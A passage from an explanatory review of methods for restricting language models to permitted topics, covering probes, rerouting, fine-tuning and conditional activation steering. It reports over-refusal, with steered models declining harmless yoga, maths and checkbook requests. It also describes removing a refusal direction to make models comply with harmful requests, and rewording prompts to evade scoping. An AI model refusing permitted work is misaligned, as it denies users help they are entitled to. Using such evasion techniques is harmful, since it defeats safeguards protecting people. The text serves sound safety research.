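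When most requests are in scope, a method can reject more valid requests than invalid ones. Suppose again that 95% of 10,000 requests are in scope. At the rates for language tasks, the probe would correctly reject 455 requests and wrongly reject 1,805. Rerouting would correctly reject 395 and wrongly reject 950, while preference optimisation would correctly reject 270 and wrongly reject 95. Preference optimisation would make the fewest errors overall, but it also lowered the quality of the answers. Its score on sentiment analysis fell from 57 to 41.

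Rerouting over-rejects for a different reason. Its retain loss keeps the hidden states of valid requests from changing much, so the model still refuses the valid requests that it already refused under the system prompt. The rejection rates with and without rerouting are nearly identical. Supervised fine-tuning removes these mistaken refusals and nearly doubles the task score, because it also trains the model on the permitted tasks. Adding rerouting after fine-tuning kept the higher score but brought back many mistaken refusals on mathematics and programs. The combined method rejected 34% of valid program requests, while fine-tuning alone rejected almost none.

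### Few examples, or few kinds of example

Each method's data requirements include both the number of examples and their variety. Yunis and colleagues report that most methods work quite well with as few as 128 examples, which a company could write in a day.

But the curves behind this finding differ from task to task. With sentiment analysis in scope, preference optimisation and the probe rejected requests reliably at every size, while the results for rerouting rose and fell with no clear pattern. With summarisation in scope, the methods based on supervised fine-tuning did best in the middle of the range. For program execution, the curves are so noisy that the only clear result is that the probe did well. On this task, preference optimisation also needed more data before the model answered valid requests well. Yunis and colleagues say it is hard to make general comments.

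The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that methods using internal representations need fewer examples than output-level training. The probe was the most stable method across all sizes, but preference optimisation matched it on sentiment analysis. Rerouting was the least stable.

The variety of the rejected requests has a clearer effect. In a second experiment, Yunis and colleagues kept the reject set at 2,048 requests but varied the number of categories they came from, from one to six. The table uses their results for Mistral with one and six categories. Each number is the average percentage of requests rejected from question answering, GSM8K and Alpaca, none of which appeared in training.

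| Method | Sentiment analysis: 1 | 6 | Summarisation: 1 | 6 | Program execution: 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 52 | 52 | 31 | 31 | 27 | 27 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39 | 68 | 49 | 89 | 9 | 21 |
| Preference optimisation | 82 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 35 | 73 |
| Probe | 28 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 89 | 99 |
| Rerouting | 74 | 66 | 99 | 99 | 93 | 43 |
| Fine-tuning, then rerouting | 94 | 99 | 21 | 100 | 85 | 100 |

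When the reject set had only one category, rerouting beat supervised fine-tuning by a wide margin on all three tasks. This supports the claim that rerouting suits a narrow reject set, at least compared with supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation came closer to rerouting and beat it on sentiment analysis.

Training the probe to reject a second category of request can help a lot. With sentiment analysis in scope and only summarisation requests as examples to reject, the probe rejected 28% of requests from the unseen categories and 2% of those from Alpaca. When text completion requests were added to the examples to reject, it rejected every out-of-scope test request, although the total number of examples was the same. Summarisation requests usually contain a long article, so the first probe may have learned little more than to accept short requests. A second kind of example to reject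 would make that shortcut less useful.

Even with six reject categories, supervised fine-tuning on Mistral rejected unseen requests less reliably than the probe, preference optimisation and the combined method on every task. The claim that it works best when the reject set is varied therefore doesn't hold here. Its strengths were good answers and very few mistaken refusals.

In one of the stress tests on Granite, with six reject categories and sentiment analysis in scope, the fine-tuned version rejected nearly every request from the three unseen categories, while rerouting rejected 19%. On Mistral, supervised fine-tuning failed the same test almost completely, and rerouting did far better. The best method depends on the model as well as the data, so a company can't assume that a result for Mistral will hold for the model it uses.

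Rerouting also declines unevenly as variety increases. With sentiment analysis in scope, it rejected 99% of unseen requests when there were five reject categories and 66% when there were six. Between five and six categories, its rejection of summarisation requests, which were in the training set, fell from 100% to 0.4%, the same rate as with the system prompt alone. A similar drop occurred with program execution in scope, but not with summarisation in scope.

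Yunis and colleagues suggest that the training cannot easily make the representations of many different requests orthogonal to their old ones at once. That is plausible, but a sudden failure after near-perfect results looks more like a training run that went wrong than a gradual limit. Their experiment on the number of examples also used all six reject categories, so the instability of rerouting with more data and its failure with more variety may be the same problem.

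### Neighbouring tasks and narrower scopes

Toxic language detection is the task in this study most similar to sentiment analysis, since both involve judging the tone of a short text. It therefore gives a rough test of how the methods handle out-of-scope requests that resemble in-scope ones. When the reject set contained five other categories, supervised fine-tuning rejected only 3% of toxic-language requests and preference optimisation 24%. The probe rejected 85%, rerouting 88% and the combined method 89%.

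Adding about 341 toxic-language requests to the reject set removed most of this gap. Preference optimisation, the probe and the combined method then rejected every toxic-language request in the test, and supervised fine-tuning rejected 81%. However, the probe also wrongly rejected 21% of valid sentiment requests, up from 12%. Its 85% was also unreliable, because its rejection rate for toxic-language requests fluctuated between 4% and 88% as the reject set grew from one category to five.

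Yunis and colleagues also tested scopes that covered only part of a category. A model might have to summarise news articles, for example, but reject requests to summarise anything else. For sentiment analysis, they put one task in scope and the other sentiment tasks out of scope.

When the reject examples used in training came only from unrelated categories, the model rejected 95% of the other sentiment requests with rerouting, 91% with the probe, 78% with preference optimisation and 7% with supervised fine-tuning. When the reject examples included the other sentiment tasks, every trained method rejected at least 89% of those requests, and supervised fine-tuning rejected 100%.

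With the neighbouring sentiment tasks in its reject set, preference optimisation rejected no valid requests but answered almost all of them incorrectly. Its accuracy was under 1%, compared with 47% for the system prompt and about 95% for supervised fine-tuning. A company that checked only whether its chatbot answered or declined requests would have missed this problem.

The news test gave similar results when training included no other summarisation tasks. Rerouting, the combined method and the probe rejected those tasks well, while output-level training did not. Only the probe wrongly rejected requests to summarise news. When other summarisation tasks were the only reject examples, however, both versions of rerouting did very poorly on unrelated categories and preference optimisation did quite well. This contradicts the advice to use rerouting for narrow reject sets. The contents of a reject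 set seem to matter as much as how narrow it is.

These tests probably make a narrow scope look easier to enforce than it is. The neighbouring tasks always came from different datasets than the permitted task, so a model could tell them apart by the style of the instructions or the source of the texts. An assistant meant to explain one bank's mortgages but not a competitor's could not rely on those differences.

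### Model size and difficult settings

To study the effect of model size, Yunis and colleagues scoped Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to sentiment analysis. Larger models generally did better, and the probe did especially poorly on the small ones. The researchers suggest that small models, which have shorter hidden states, pack information more tightly, so a small probe cannot easily separate it. This explanation is based on a single permitted task, and later work with small models, described below, gives a reason to doubt it.

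Rerouting was much harder to set up than the other methods. The best layers to target differed between models, and the weight on the rerouting loss strongly affected the results. On Granite, a small change in the number of training steps could also change the results sharply. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation were far less sensitive.

The comparison may partly reflect this sensitivity. Yunis and colleagues chose each method's default learning rate and number of steps (128 for rerouting) using one problem, sentiment analysis with four reject categories. A method that depends heavily on its settings would get worse results than the others when the permitted task or the reject set changes, so some of rerouting's failures might disappear with new settings. But a company would have to find those settings, and it would need a varied test set to notice when they were wrong.

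Preference optimisation generally improved as the rank of its low-rank adapters increased, but rerouting did best at some intermediate rank and worse at the highest. The limited capacity of a rank-16 adapter is therefore not the only obstacle to rerouting many kinds of request. Yunis and colleagues suspect that the optimisation itself becomes harder in more dimensions.

The IBM researchers recommend starting with supervised fine-tuning or a probe unless varied reject examples are hard to get. They consider the probe's extra computation a drawback, but the amount should be small because the probe uses hidden states that the language model must compute anyway before it answers.

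### What training changes inside the model

Output-level training and rerouting affect different parts of a request. To see this, Yunis and colleagues ran the same requests through Mistral before and after training and compared each token's hidden states. They used cosine distance, which is 0 if a hidden state still points in its old direction and 1 if it is now at a right angle to it. They averaged these distances into maps with one row per layer and one column per token position, counted back from the end of the request.

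Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation changed the hidden states only near the end of the request, while rerouting changed them throughout. The combined method produced both a broad change and a distinct one at the end.

The training losses partly explain this. Supervised fine-tuning rewards the right reply, and the model can produce a refusal by changing how it processes the last few tokens before the reply begins. The rerouting loss applies to the hidden states, so a model that changed only those of the last few tokens would still have a high loss.

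Rerouting changed the hidden states much less on categories absent from training, though still more than the output-level methods, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Those two made only small changes, in the deeper layers and at the end of the request. This fits the rejection rates, since a method that barely changes the hidden states for an unfamiliar request cannot reliably block it.

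Yunis and colleagues think the broad change also makes rerouting harder to get around. If a refusal depends on a few positions at the end of a request, rewording the text near them may be enough to prevent it. The researchers tested scoped models on requests that had been reworded or placed in longer conversations to avoid rejection. The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning often failed on Mistral, preference optimisation gave uneven results, and the two rerouting methods generally held up better, though no method was close to perfect.

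The maps don't establish that explanation. The probe doesn't change any hidden states, and it also did well on most of these tests. Its main weakness was conversations where an out-of-scope request followed a valid one. It averages the hidden states of all the tokens, so the valid part of the conversation pulls the average towards acceptance. A probe that used only the latest message might avoid this, but it would lack the context to classify a short follow-up question.

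### Keeping a small model to science questions

In 2025, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues examined the question of model size in a project that began at a hackathon. They tried to restrict the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 to questions about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They took their questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that OffTopicEval also uses, and treated the humanities, the social sciences and a mixed group of other subjects as out of scope.

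MMLU questions have four possible answers, A to D, so Delcourt and colleagues used a fifth letter, E, to stand for refusal. They compared the model's scores for the five letters and took the highest-scoring letter as its answer. Successful scoping would leave accuracy on STEM questions unchanged and bring accuracy on all others close to zero.

The researchers built the gate with logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe. At every fifth layer, they trained separate classifiers on the outputs of the layer's two main components, attention and the feed-forward network. They kept the classifier with the highest accuracy on validation questions. If it classified a question as non-STEM, the system refused to answer. Otherwise, the language model answered as usual.

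The best classifiers were more than 90% accurate on both models. With the gate, the models' accuracy was below 1% on the humanities and social sciences and at most 5% on any non-STEM group. Without the gate, the models answered about as many non-STEM questions correctly as STEM questions. Their accuracy on STEM questions was 33% (1B) and 48% (3B).

These numbers also give a rough idea of how many questions got past the gate. If a model correctly answers a third to a half of the questions it receives, an overall accuracy of 5% means that about 10% to 15% of all the questions reached it. The questions that got through were in the mixed group, which includes medicine and nutrition. These subjects are much closer to biology than history or law is, so the gate seems to have worked least well on closely related subjects.

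The gate also blocked some valid questions. Delcourt and colleagues report that STEM accuracy decreased by 18% for the 1B model and 6.5% for the 3B model. These are probably relative decreases rather than percentage points, with accuracy falling from 33% to about 27% for the 1B model and from 48% to about 45% for the 3B model. That would mean the gates wrongly rejected roughly one valid question in six and one in fifteen, respectively. A drop of 18 percentage points would leave the 1B model at 15%, and its gate would have to reject more than half of all STEM questions, which is hard to reconcile with a classifier that is over 90% accurate.

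A linear probe worked on a model with 1 billion parameters, although the IBM team's larger, nonlinear probe had done badly on models of that size. This weakens the idea that small models pack their information too tightly for a probe to read. The difference may come from the tasks, from the IBM probe's averaging over all tokens and layers, or from its many weights, which make it prone to overfitting a few thousand examples.

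The result is also fairly good evidence that the models encode the subject of a question linearly. Valid and invalid questions had the same multiple-choice format, so the gate couldn't succeed just by recognising exam questions, though numbers and formulas could still have helped it. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues found a similar pattern in 11 models, where flat boundaries separated six scientific topics, most clearly in the deeper layers.

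Asking the models directly was much less effective. Delcourt and colleagues tried instructing the models to refuse non-STEM questions, and also tried a two-step prompt that had them first judge whether the question was about STEM. These prompts either changed little or reduced accuracy on all subjects. The models' hidden states therefore distinguished STEM from other subjects far better than their behaviour did.

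Fine-tuning had a small effect. For the 1B model, it reduced accuracy by more than 5% on each non-STEM group and by less than 1% on STEM. The procedure was unusual, so these results are weak evidence about output-level training in general. Delcourt and colleagues first set a random 10% of the model's parameters to zero, then trained it to predict text while penalising activity in one part of the network on out-of-domain text. The in-domain data covered only biology and the out-of-domain data was a general collection of text, whereas the gate was trained on MMLU questions. Because the two methods had different information about where the boundary lay, the comparison cannot show which needs fewer examples.

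A multiple-choice test also leaves out much of what scoping involves. The model only has to choose a letter, so the test cannot detect a worse explanation, a partial answer or a refusal that comes halfway through a reply. Each question is separate and has one labelled subject, while a real user might ask for help with the statistics in a history essay. The gate's training data also included all the out-of-scope subject groups, so the experiment shows that a linear gate can separate known subjects, but it doesn't test how the gate would treat a request for a poem, a recipe or anything else that isn't an exam question.

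## Conditional steering: refusing everything outside one domain

Delcourt and colleagues' gate stops a question before the model begins to answer it. With steering, the model can write the refusal itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single vector was enough to switch refusals on or off in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

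### One vector that makes a model refuse

To find the vector for a model, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through it. At every layer, and for each token that the chat format places after the user's instruction, they computed the difference between the mean hidden states of the two sets. They kept the vector *r* that worked best on a small validation set. When they removed the component along *r* from every hidden state, the models complied with harmful requests that they normally refused. When they added *r* at one layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous".

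The way they built *r* explains this:

average harmless hidden state + *r* = average harmful hidden state.

Steering adds the same vector *r* to the model's activations whatever the user asks, so it shifts them as much for a question about yoga as for a request for malware.

Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, and every direction in these cones controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a separate direction for each, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing unwanted requests and refusing valid ones. The directions share a core of SAE features,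 and the features specific to one kind mainly affect the style of the refusal. One vector may therefore still be enough for a developer who only wants the model to decline.

HARC uses separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which also appear at different tokens. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness direction in the hidden states of the instruction and the refusal direction in those of the tokens after it. Conditional steering likewise uses one vector to recognise a request and another to cause the refusal.

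### How conditional activation steering works

Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced the method, known as CAST, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

The refusal vector *v* comes from 10,000 contrasting pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair start with the same ordinary instruction, but one continues with the opening of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and the other with the opening of an answer ("Sure! Let me"). The pairs combine 100 instructions with 100 openings of each kind. Because the instruction is the same within each pair, the vector should reflect refusing rather than any particular subject.

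The condition vector *c* comes from two contrasting groups of prompts, such as health questions and other requests. For each layer, Lee and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt, centred these averages, and took the first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. This calculation doesn't use the labels, so it separates the two groups only if the difference between them is the largest source of variation. The result also depends on how the averages are centred. This step was corrected in July 2025 in IBM's *activation steering* (2024), the code library for the method, and the library's instructions now recommend a pairwise version to come closer to the published results.

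The update rule is

*h*′ = *h* + *f*(sim(*h*, *p*)) · *αv*, where *p* = *kc* and *k* = (*h* · *c*)/(*c* · *c*).

Here *p* is the projection of *h* onto *c*, "sim" is the cosine, and *α* is the steering strength. The function *f* equals 1 if the similarity is above a threshold *θ* and 0 otherwise, or the reverse. Since *k* has the same sign as *h* · *c*, the similarity simplifies to

sim(*h*, *kc*) = *k*(*h* · *c*) / (‖*h*‖ |*k*| ‖*c*‖) = |*h* · *c*| / (‖*h*‖ ‖*c*‖) = |cos(*h*, *c*)|.

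Suppose a health assistant's hidden states have only two numbers, *c* is (1, 0), and the assistant refuses whenever the similarity is 0.7 or lower. A question about flu with the hidden state (4, 3) has the projection (4, 0) and a similarity of 16/(5·4) = 0.8, so the model answers normally. A question about copyright with the hidden state (3, 4) has a similarity of 9/(5·3) = 0.6, so the model adds the refusal vector *v*, scaled by *α*. If the hidden state at a later layer is (2, 1), *v* is (−1, 2), and *α* is 1.7, steering changes the hidden state to (2, 1) + 1.7·(−1, 2) = (0.3, 4.4).

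CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt, but steers every token of the reply. On Llama-3.1 8B, it checks for health questions at layer 3 and steers at layers 17 to 24, with a separate refusal vector for each of those layers.

Because of the absolute value, a hidden state of (−4, 3) also scores 0.8 and counts as a health question, even though it points the opposite way along *c*. The accepted region is a pair of cones around an axis, whereas a linear probe accepts everything on one side of a flat surface. CAST's success is therefore only indirect evidence that models encode topic boundaries linearly. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to each entry of the projection, but this hardly changes small entries.

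The check also uses hidden states without centring them. Suppose health questions have a component *m* + *d* along *c* and other requests have *m* − *d*, where *m* is shared by all prompts and *d* is positive. Health questions then have the larger absolute value if *m* is positive and the smaller one if *m* is negative. If *m* is zero, both groups have the same absolute value. This probably explains why the method has to try both versions of the rule.

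A grid search over the first half of the layers finds the layer, the threshold and whether steering triggers above or below that threshold, based on the highest F1 score on the training prompts. The F1 score balances missed requests against false alarms. Lee and colleagues set the refusal vector's layers and strength by hand. The threshold for harmful prompts was 0.048 on Hermes 2 Pro and 0.558 on Zephyr, and the steering strength ranged from 1.1 to 26 across models, so a company can't copy one model's settings to another.

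### Refusing harmful prompts

Lee and colleagues first tested whether CAST could make models refuse harmful prompts and still answer harmless ones. They fitted the condition vector to 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and the same number of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows what percentage of the prompts each model refused, for four of the seven models.

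| Model | Harmful: original | Always steered | CAST | Harmless: original | Always steered | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

The condition removed nearly all the mistaken refusals that constant steering caused, but it also let some harmful prompts through. On Hermes 2 Pro, constant steering led the model to refuse 98% of harmful prompts, so the condition must account for most of the 17% that CAST missed. On Danube 3, the refusal vector itself was the weak part, since even constant steering left 23% of harmful prompts unrefused.

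In both the training and test sets, the harmful prompts were based on SORRY-Bench, a harm benchmark, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. The gate could therefore exploit any difference in style between the two collections. The next experiment largely removed that shortcut.

### Answering only one category

To create finer categories, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,300 Alpaca instructions as five requests, one each involving sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. The original instructions formed a sixth category. They used 700 prompts per category for training and 500 for testing. For the health condition vector, for example, they used 700 health prompts, repeated five times to match the 3,500 prompts from the other five categories.

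A developer can use the same health vector to make a model refuse health questions or refuse everything else. Changing "if health, refuse" to "if not health, refuse" only requires reversing the comparison with the threshold. The second rule turns the model into a health assistant, and the developer doesn't have to list the subjects it should decline.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the reversed rule also covers subjects missing from training by adding four: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. The steered models refused these too, although how reliably depended on the permitted category. In most categories, CAST also did better than prompting the model to comply with requests in the permitted category and refuse all others.

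Restricting a model to one category worked better the further that category was from the others. Lee and colleagues measured this distance by using a separate model to turn sentences into vectors and averaging the cosine distance between the permitted category's training prompts and the other categories' test prompts. They compared this average with the increase in refusals outside the permitted category. For example, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other requests more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions.

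This is a problem for ordinary companies, whose permitted subjects are usually much closer to legal advice than to hate speech. An insurer's chatbot, for example, should answer some questions about contracts, illnesses, cars and money but decline others.

The evidence for the pattern comes from only five permitted categories, and the measure may exaggerate it. When hate speech is the permitted category, the requests to block include legal questions, health questions and everyday tasks, which models normally answer, so refusals can increase a lot. They may increase less when legal opinions are permitted, because the requests to block then include hate speech, some of which the model may already refuse. The measure also doesn't count mistaken refusals of permitted requests.

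The settings that the grid search found suggest another reason for the difference. On both Llama-3.1 8B and Hermes 2 Pro, a request counted as hate speech if its similarity to the condition vector was above a threshold, but as a legal opinion if its similarity was below one, which was 0.03 on Llama and 0.021 on Hermes. A model restricted to legal opinions therefore answers any request whose hidden state has a low enough similarity to the condition vector. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, which is low enough to count as legal on both models. Real hidden states aren't random, but the model could easily answer an unfamiliar request for the same reason.

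Conditions can also be combined. Lee and colleagues made a model refuse both hate speech and legal questions by steering whenever either condition was met. IBM's *CAST* demonstration blocks only legal questions. An assistant with two permitted subjects would instead need to refuse only requests that match neither. Each added subject is another one that an out-of-scope request could match by mistake.

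### Six versions of the same prompts

The rewriting makes this a stricter test of whether a gate can distinguish subjects than the IBM comparison of six methods, in which the tasks also differed in format. GPT-4o had to keep each instruction's sentence structure, first word and approximate length, so a gate can't separate the versions by length or by recognising exam questions. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" in the legal version and "Write three factors affecting digestive well-being" in the health version.

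However, the same instructions to GPT-4o excluded the requests that are hardest to classify. Each prompt had to belong to its category "definitely and explicitly and undeniably" and contain nothing from the others. The data should therefore have no prompt like a patient's question about whether to sue over a wrong diagnosis, which is both legal and medical. The prompts are also only one or two sentences long, without the background and small talk that real customers add. Like the IBM team's probe, CAST averages over all tokens, so it could accept a long message with a short off-topic request at the end.

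The categories are unusual for scoping. The four unseen ones came from the same list of sensitive subjects as the five in training, so refusing them is little evidence that the model would also refuse requests for poems or Python code. The legal category included general information, such as a summary of intellectual property law, which is close to an ordinary Alpaca request. This similarity may partly explain why legal opinions were hard to isolate.

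Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any expression from a list that included "illegal", "harmful" and "consequences". A helpful answer about the law or medicines could easily contain one of these words, so the refusal rates for legal and health questions may be too high.

### More examples soon stop helping

CAST's performance levelled off early as Lee and colleagues added training examples. They attribute this to the method using representations that the model already has. A few examples are enough to locate a direction, and more mostly reduce the noise in the estimate. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the random error of an average, which makes little difference once the error is small.

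A company can therefore build a first version quickly. Lee and colleagues could repeat most of their experiments within an hour, most of it spent on the grid search. But the plateau also limits the benefit of collecting more data. If legal questions and ordinary requests overlap along the condition vector, ten thousand more examples will only give a more precise estimate of the same inadequate direction. Output-level training can change the representations, so it may keep improving with extra examples for longer. Lee and colleagues did not train a model on the same prompts for comparison, so their plateau doesn't establish that CAST needs fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

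### Maths problems that set off the gate

CAST can fail completely on harmless requests of an unfamiliar kind. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) used it to make three models refuse harmful prompts, then gave the models maths problems. CAST reduced all three models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, from between 79% and 96% to 0%. Their accuracy on a set of competition problems was also 0%. Sheng and colleagues conclude that CAST's gate mistook the problems for malicious prompts and triggered refusals.

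Researchers who propose a rival method may not get the best results from the older one. In the same comparison, circuit breakers reduced Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 81% to 48%, although Simko and colleagues had found no loss with the released Llama-3 version. But a second group confirmed the result for CAST. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that CAST reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 74.6% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1 8B and from 82.9% to 1.1% on Qwen2.5 7B.

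The grid search only ensures that the threshold separates the two groups in the training data. Maths problems resemble neither harmful prompts nor everyday instructions, so they could fall on either side of it. Similarly, a scoped assistant might correctly refuse an off-topic request unlike any in the training data, but the search doesn't ensure that it will.

Kwon and colleagues compared CAST's gate with two others on maths problems and harmful prompts that none of the gates had used in training. One compared each request with typical harmful and harmless examples, and it missed many of the harmful prompts. The third, their own, was the most consistent. It averages the cosine between the last token's hidden state and the refusal vector over all *L* layers,

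*s* = (1/*L*) Σ cos(*h*ₗ, *v*ₗ),

and steers if *s* is above zero. With this gate, Llama-3.1 8B still solved 74.3% of the school problems.

Averaging over layers made the gate much more reliable. On Qwen2.5 7B, a version that used only one layer switched on for almost every request, so just 39% of its interventions were on harmful prompts, compared with 99% for the averaged version. But the averaged version missed 19% of harmful prompts, and lowering its threshold from 0 to −0.1 reduced its accuracy on Qwen2.5 from 92% to 44%.

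This gate detects whether the model is already likely to refuse, so it is poorly suited to keeping the model within one domain. A chat model does not normally refuse a chemistry exercise, so the score would usually stay below zero. A system prompt that limits the assistant to one job might make it likely to refuse the exercise, but Kwon and colleagues did not test this.

ALTSTEER is a method for improving the quality of refusals. It starts with the refusal vector and gradually gives more weight to a second vector that encourages explanations and safe alternatives. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of replies from Llama-3.1 8B that both refused and offered something useful rose from 13% to 79%. But across four such sets, 18% of the replies with an alternative included harmful information, up from 9% for the original model. For a shop's chatbot, the equivalent would be politely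 refusing an off-topic question and then answering it anyway.

### Categories that one direction cannot describe

A bank's customers may ask about lost cards, mortgages and opening hours. The average of the hidden states for these requests could lie between the groups, close to none of them. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes K-CAST, which is meant to avoid this problem by replacing the condition vector with stored examples. K-CAST finds the *k* training examples whose hidden states have the highest cosine similarity to the new input's, and steers according to their majority label.

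Valentino and colleagues tested this on logic rather than refusals. The task was to judge whether arguments were valid, even when their conclusions sounded absurd. Steering in one direction improved accuracy on valid arguments and steering in the other improved it on invalid ones, so the gate had to distinguish between them. Llama 3.2 3B was 77.8% accurate without steering, 81.0% with a version of CAST and 92.6% with K-CAST. On Qwen 2.5 3B, K-CAST made no difference and CAST added less than a percentage point.

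So stored examples can capture a boundary that an average loses, but not every model benefits. The vote would also have a weakness in scoping, because even a request unlike all the stored examples has nearest neighbours, which may be permitted requests. The distance-based gates in a later section address this by rejecting requests too far from anything familiar.

### Leaving permitted requests untouched

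Sheng and colleagues designed AlphaSteer to do without a yes-or-no decision. It calculates the steering vector from the hidden state itself,

*h*′ = *h* + *λMPh*,

where *λ* sets the strength and *M* and *P* are matrices. *P* removes the part of a hidden state that resembles harmless requests, and *M* turns what is left into the refusal vector.

For example, suppose hidden states have three numbers and the third is zero for every permitted request. *P* sets the first two numbers to zero and keeps the third. A permitted request at (2, 5, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0), so steering adds nothing. An unwanted request at (2, 5, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3), and Sheng and colleagues fit *M* by least squares to map such vectors to the refusal vector. Real harmless requests rarely leave any direction completely unused, so the method treats the directions they use least as unused.

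The table compares AlphaSteer with CAST in Sheng and colleagues' tests. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of disguised harmful requests that each model resisted, averaged over seven kinds of attack. The usefulness score averages two maths tests, a test of general instructions and a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Attacks resisted: original | CAST | AlphaSteer | Usefulness: original | CAST | AlphaSteer |
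|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 48.0 | 80.6 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 | 67.3 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 24.7 | 73.0 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 25.3 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer should suit a narrow job, because requests about a single subject probably leave many directions unused. But the method is linear, so it applies little steering to requests close to the permitted ones. In the example above, an out-of-scope request at (2, 5, 0.1) would get only a thirtieth of the steering applied at (2, 5, 3), and the model would probably answer it. A valid but unusual request with a large third number would be steered strongly and probably refused. Sheng and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so neither effect has been measured for topics.

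*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), or DSAS, adjusts the strength more simply. A probe scores each token, and that score scales the steering vector between zero and full strength. In the paper's tests on toxic language, DSAS achieved a better balance than AlphaSteer on three models, with the clearest difference on Qwen 2.5 7B. The scores also show developers which tokens caused the steering. A service chatbot described in the next section scales its steering by the model's uncertainty instead.

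Steering can do damage even at a well-chosen moment if the vector changes every entry of the hidden state. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds two gates for individual entries on top of CAST or DSAS. The first computes an AUROC for each entry and discards entries that don't distinguish wanted from unwanted text. With 700 examples of each kind, it keeps only entries with an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61.

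The second gate depends on the current value of each remaining entry. GAPS fits one bell curve to the entry's values in wanted text and another to its values in unwanted text, and steers the entry only if the unwanted curve is higher at the current value. If an entry averages 0 in wanted text and 2 in unwanted text, with the same spread, GAPS steers it at 1.5 but not at 0.5.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods at settings that only slightly reduced the models' general ability. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.5% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.5% with DSAS, and 0.5% with DSAS and GAPS together. They also tried to stop models from mentioning subjects such as football or babies. On Gemma-3, CAST reduced these mentions to 65% of their original level, and adding GAPS reduced them to 49%.

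In a scoped assistant, the bell curve for unwanted requests would have to cover every subject outside the company's business, not just football. It would probably be very wide, while the curve for permitted requests stayed narrow. GAPS would then steer an entry mainly when its value was unusual for a permitted request.

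## Steering a service chatbot back to its topic

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on single prompts of one or two sentences, but a service chatbot has to judge each message in the middle of a conversation. *EnSToM* (Suh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) adapts steering to this setting. It uses small models, which a company can run on its own machines when privacy rules or costs prevent it from using larger ones.

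The EnSToM paper first tests ordinary steering, which adds a refusal vector at the same strength on every turn. With only a system prompt, Llama-2 7B refused 28% of off-topic messages and answered 94% of valid ones. With the vector, it refused 80% of off-topic messages but answered only 70% of valid ones. In one example of a valid request being refused, a customer ordering personal checks asks to add a checkbook cover, and the steered chatbot apologises and says it is just an AI assistant. The paper's own method, EnSToM, keeps the vector but sets its strength separately for each message, based on how uncertain the model's predictions are partway through its layers.

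### Building the refusal vector

Suh and colleagues turn each off-topic message into a multiple-choice question. GPT-4o writes two replies to it, one that declines and returns to the topic and one that answers. The prompt lists these as options A and B in random order, so that the vector doesn't simply mean "A rather than B". One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the refusal and another with the letter of the answer. Subtracting the hidden state at the second letter from the one at the first gives a difference *d*ᵢ for each message *i*. The steering vector is

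*v* = (1/*k*) Σ *m* · *d*ᵢ/‖*d*ᵢ‖,

where *k* is the number of messages and *m* is the average length of the differences. This gives all differences the same length before averaging, so a few large ones can't dominate.

### From entropy to steering strength

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

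It is 0 when one token has all the probability. When *N* tokens are equally likely, each contributes (1/*N*) ln *N*, so the entropy is ln *N*. A fairly confident prediction spread evenly over 665 of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens therefore has an entropy of 6.5, and a more uncertain one spread over 4,915 tokens has an entropy of 8.5. (Suh and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm; these figures assume the natural one.)

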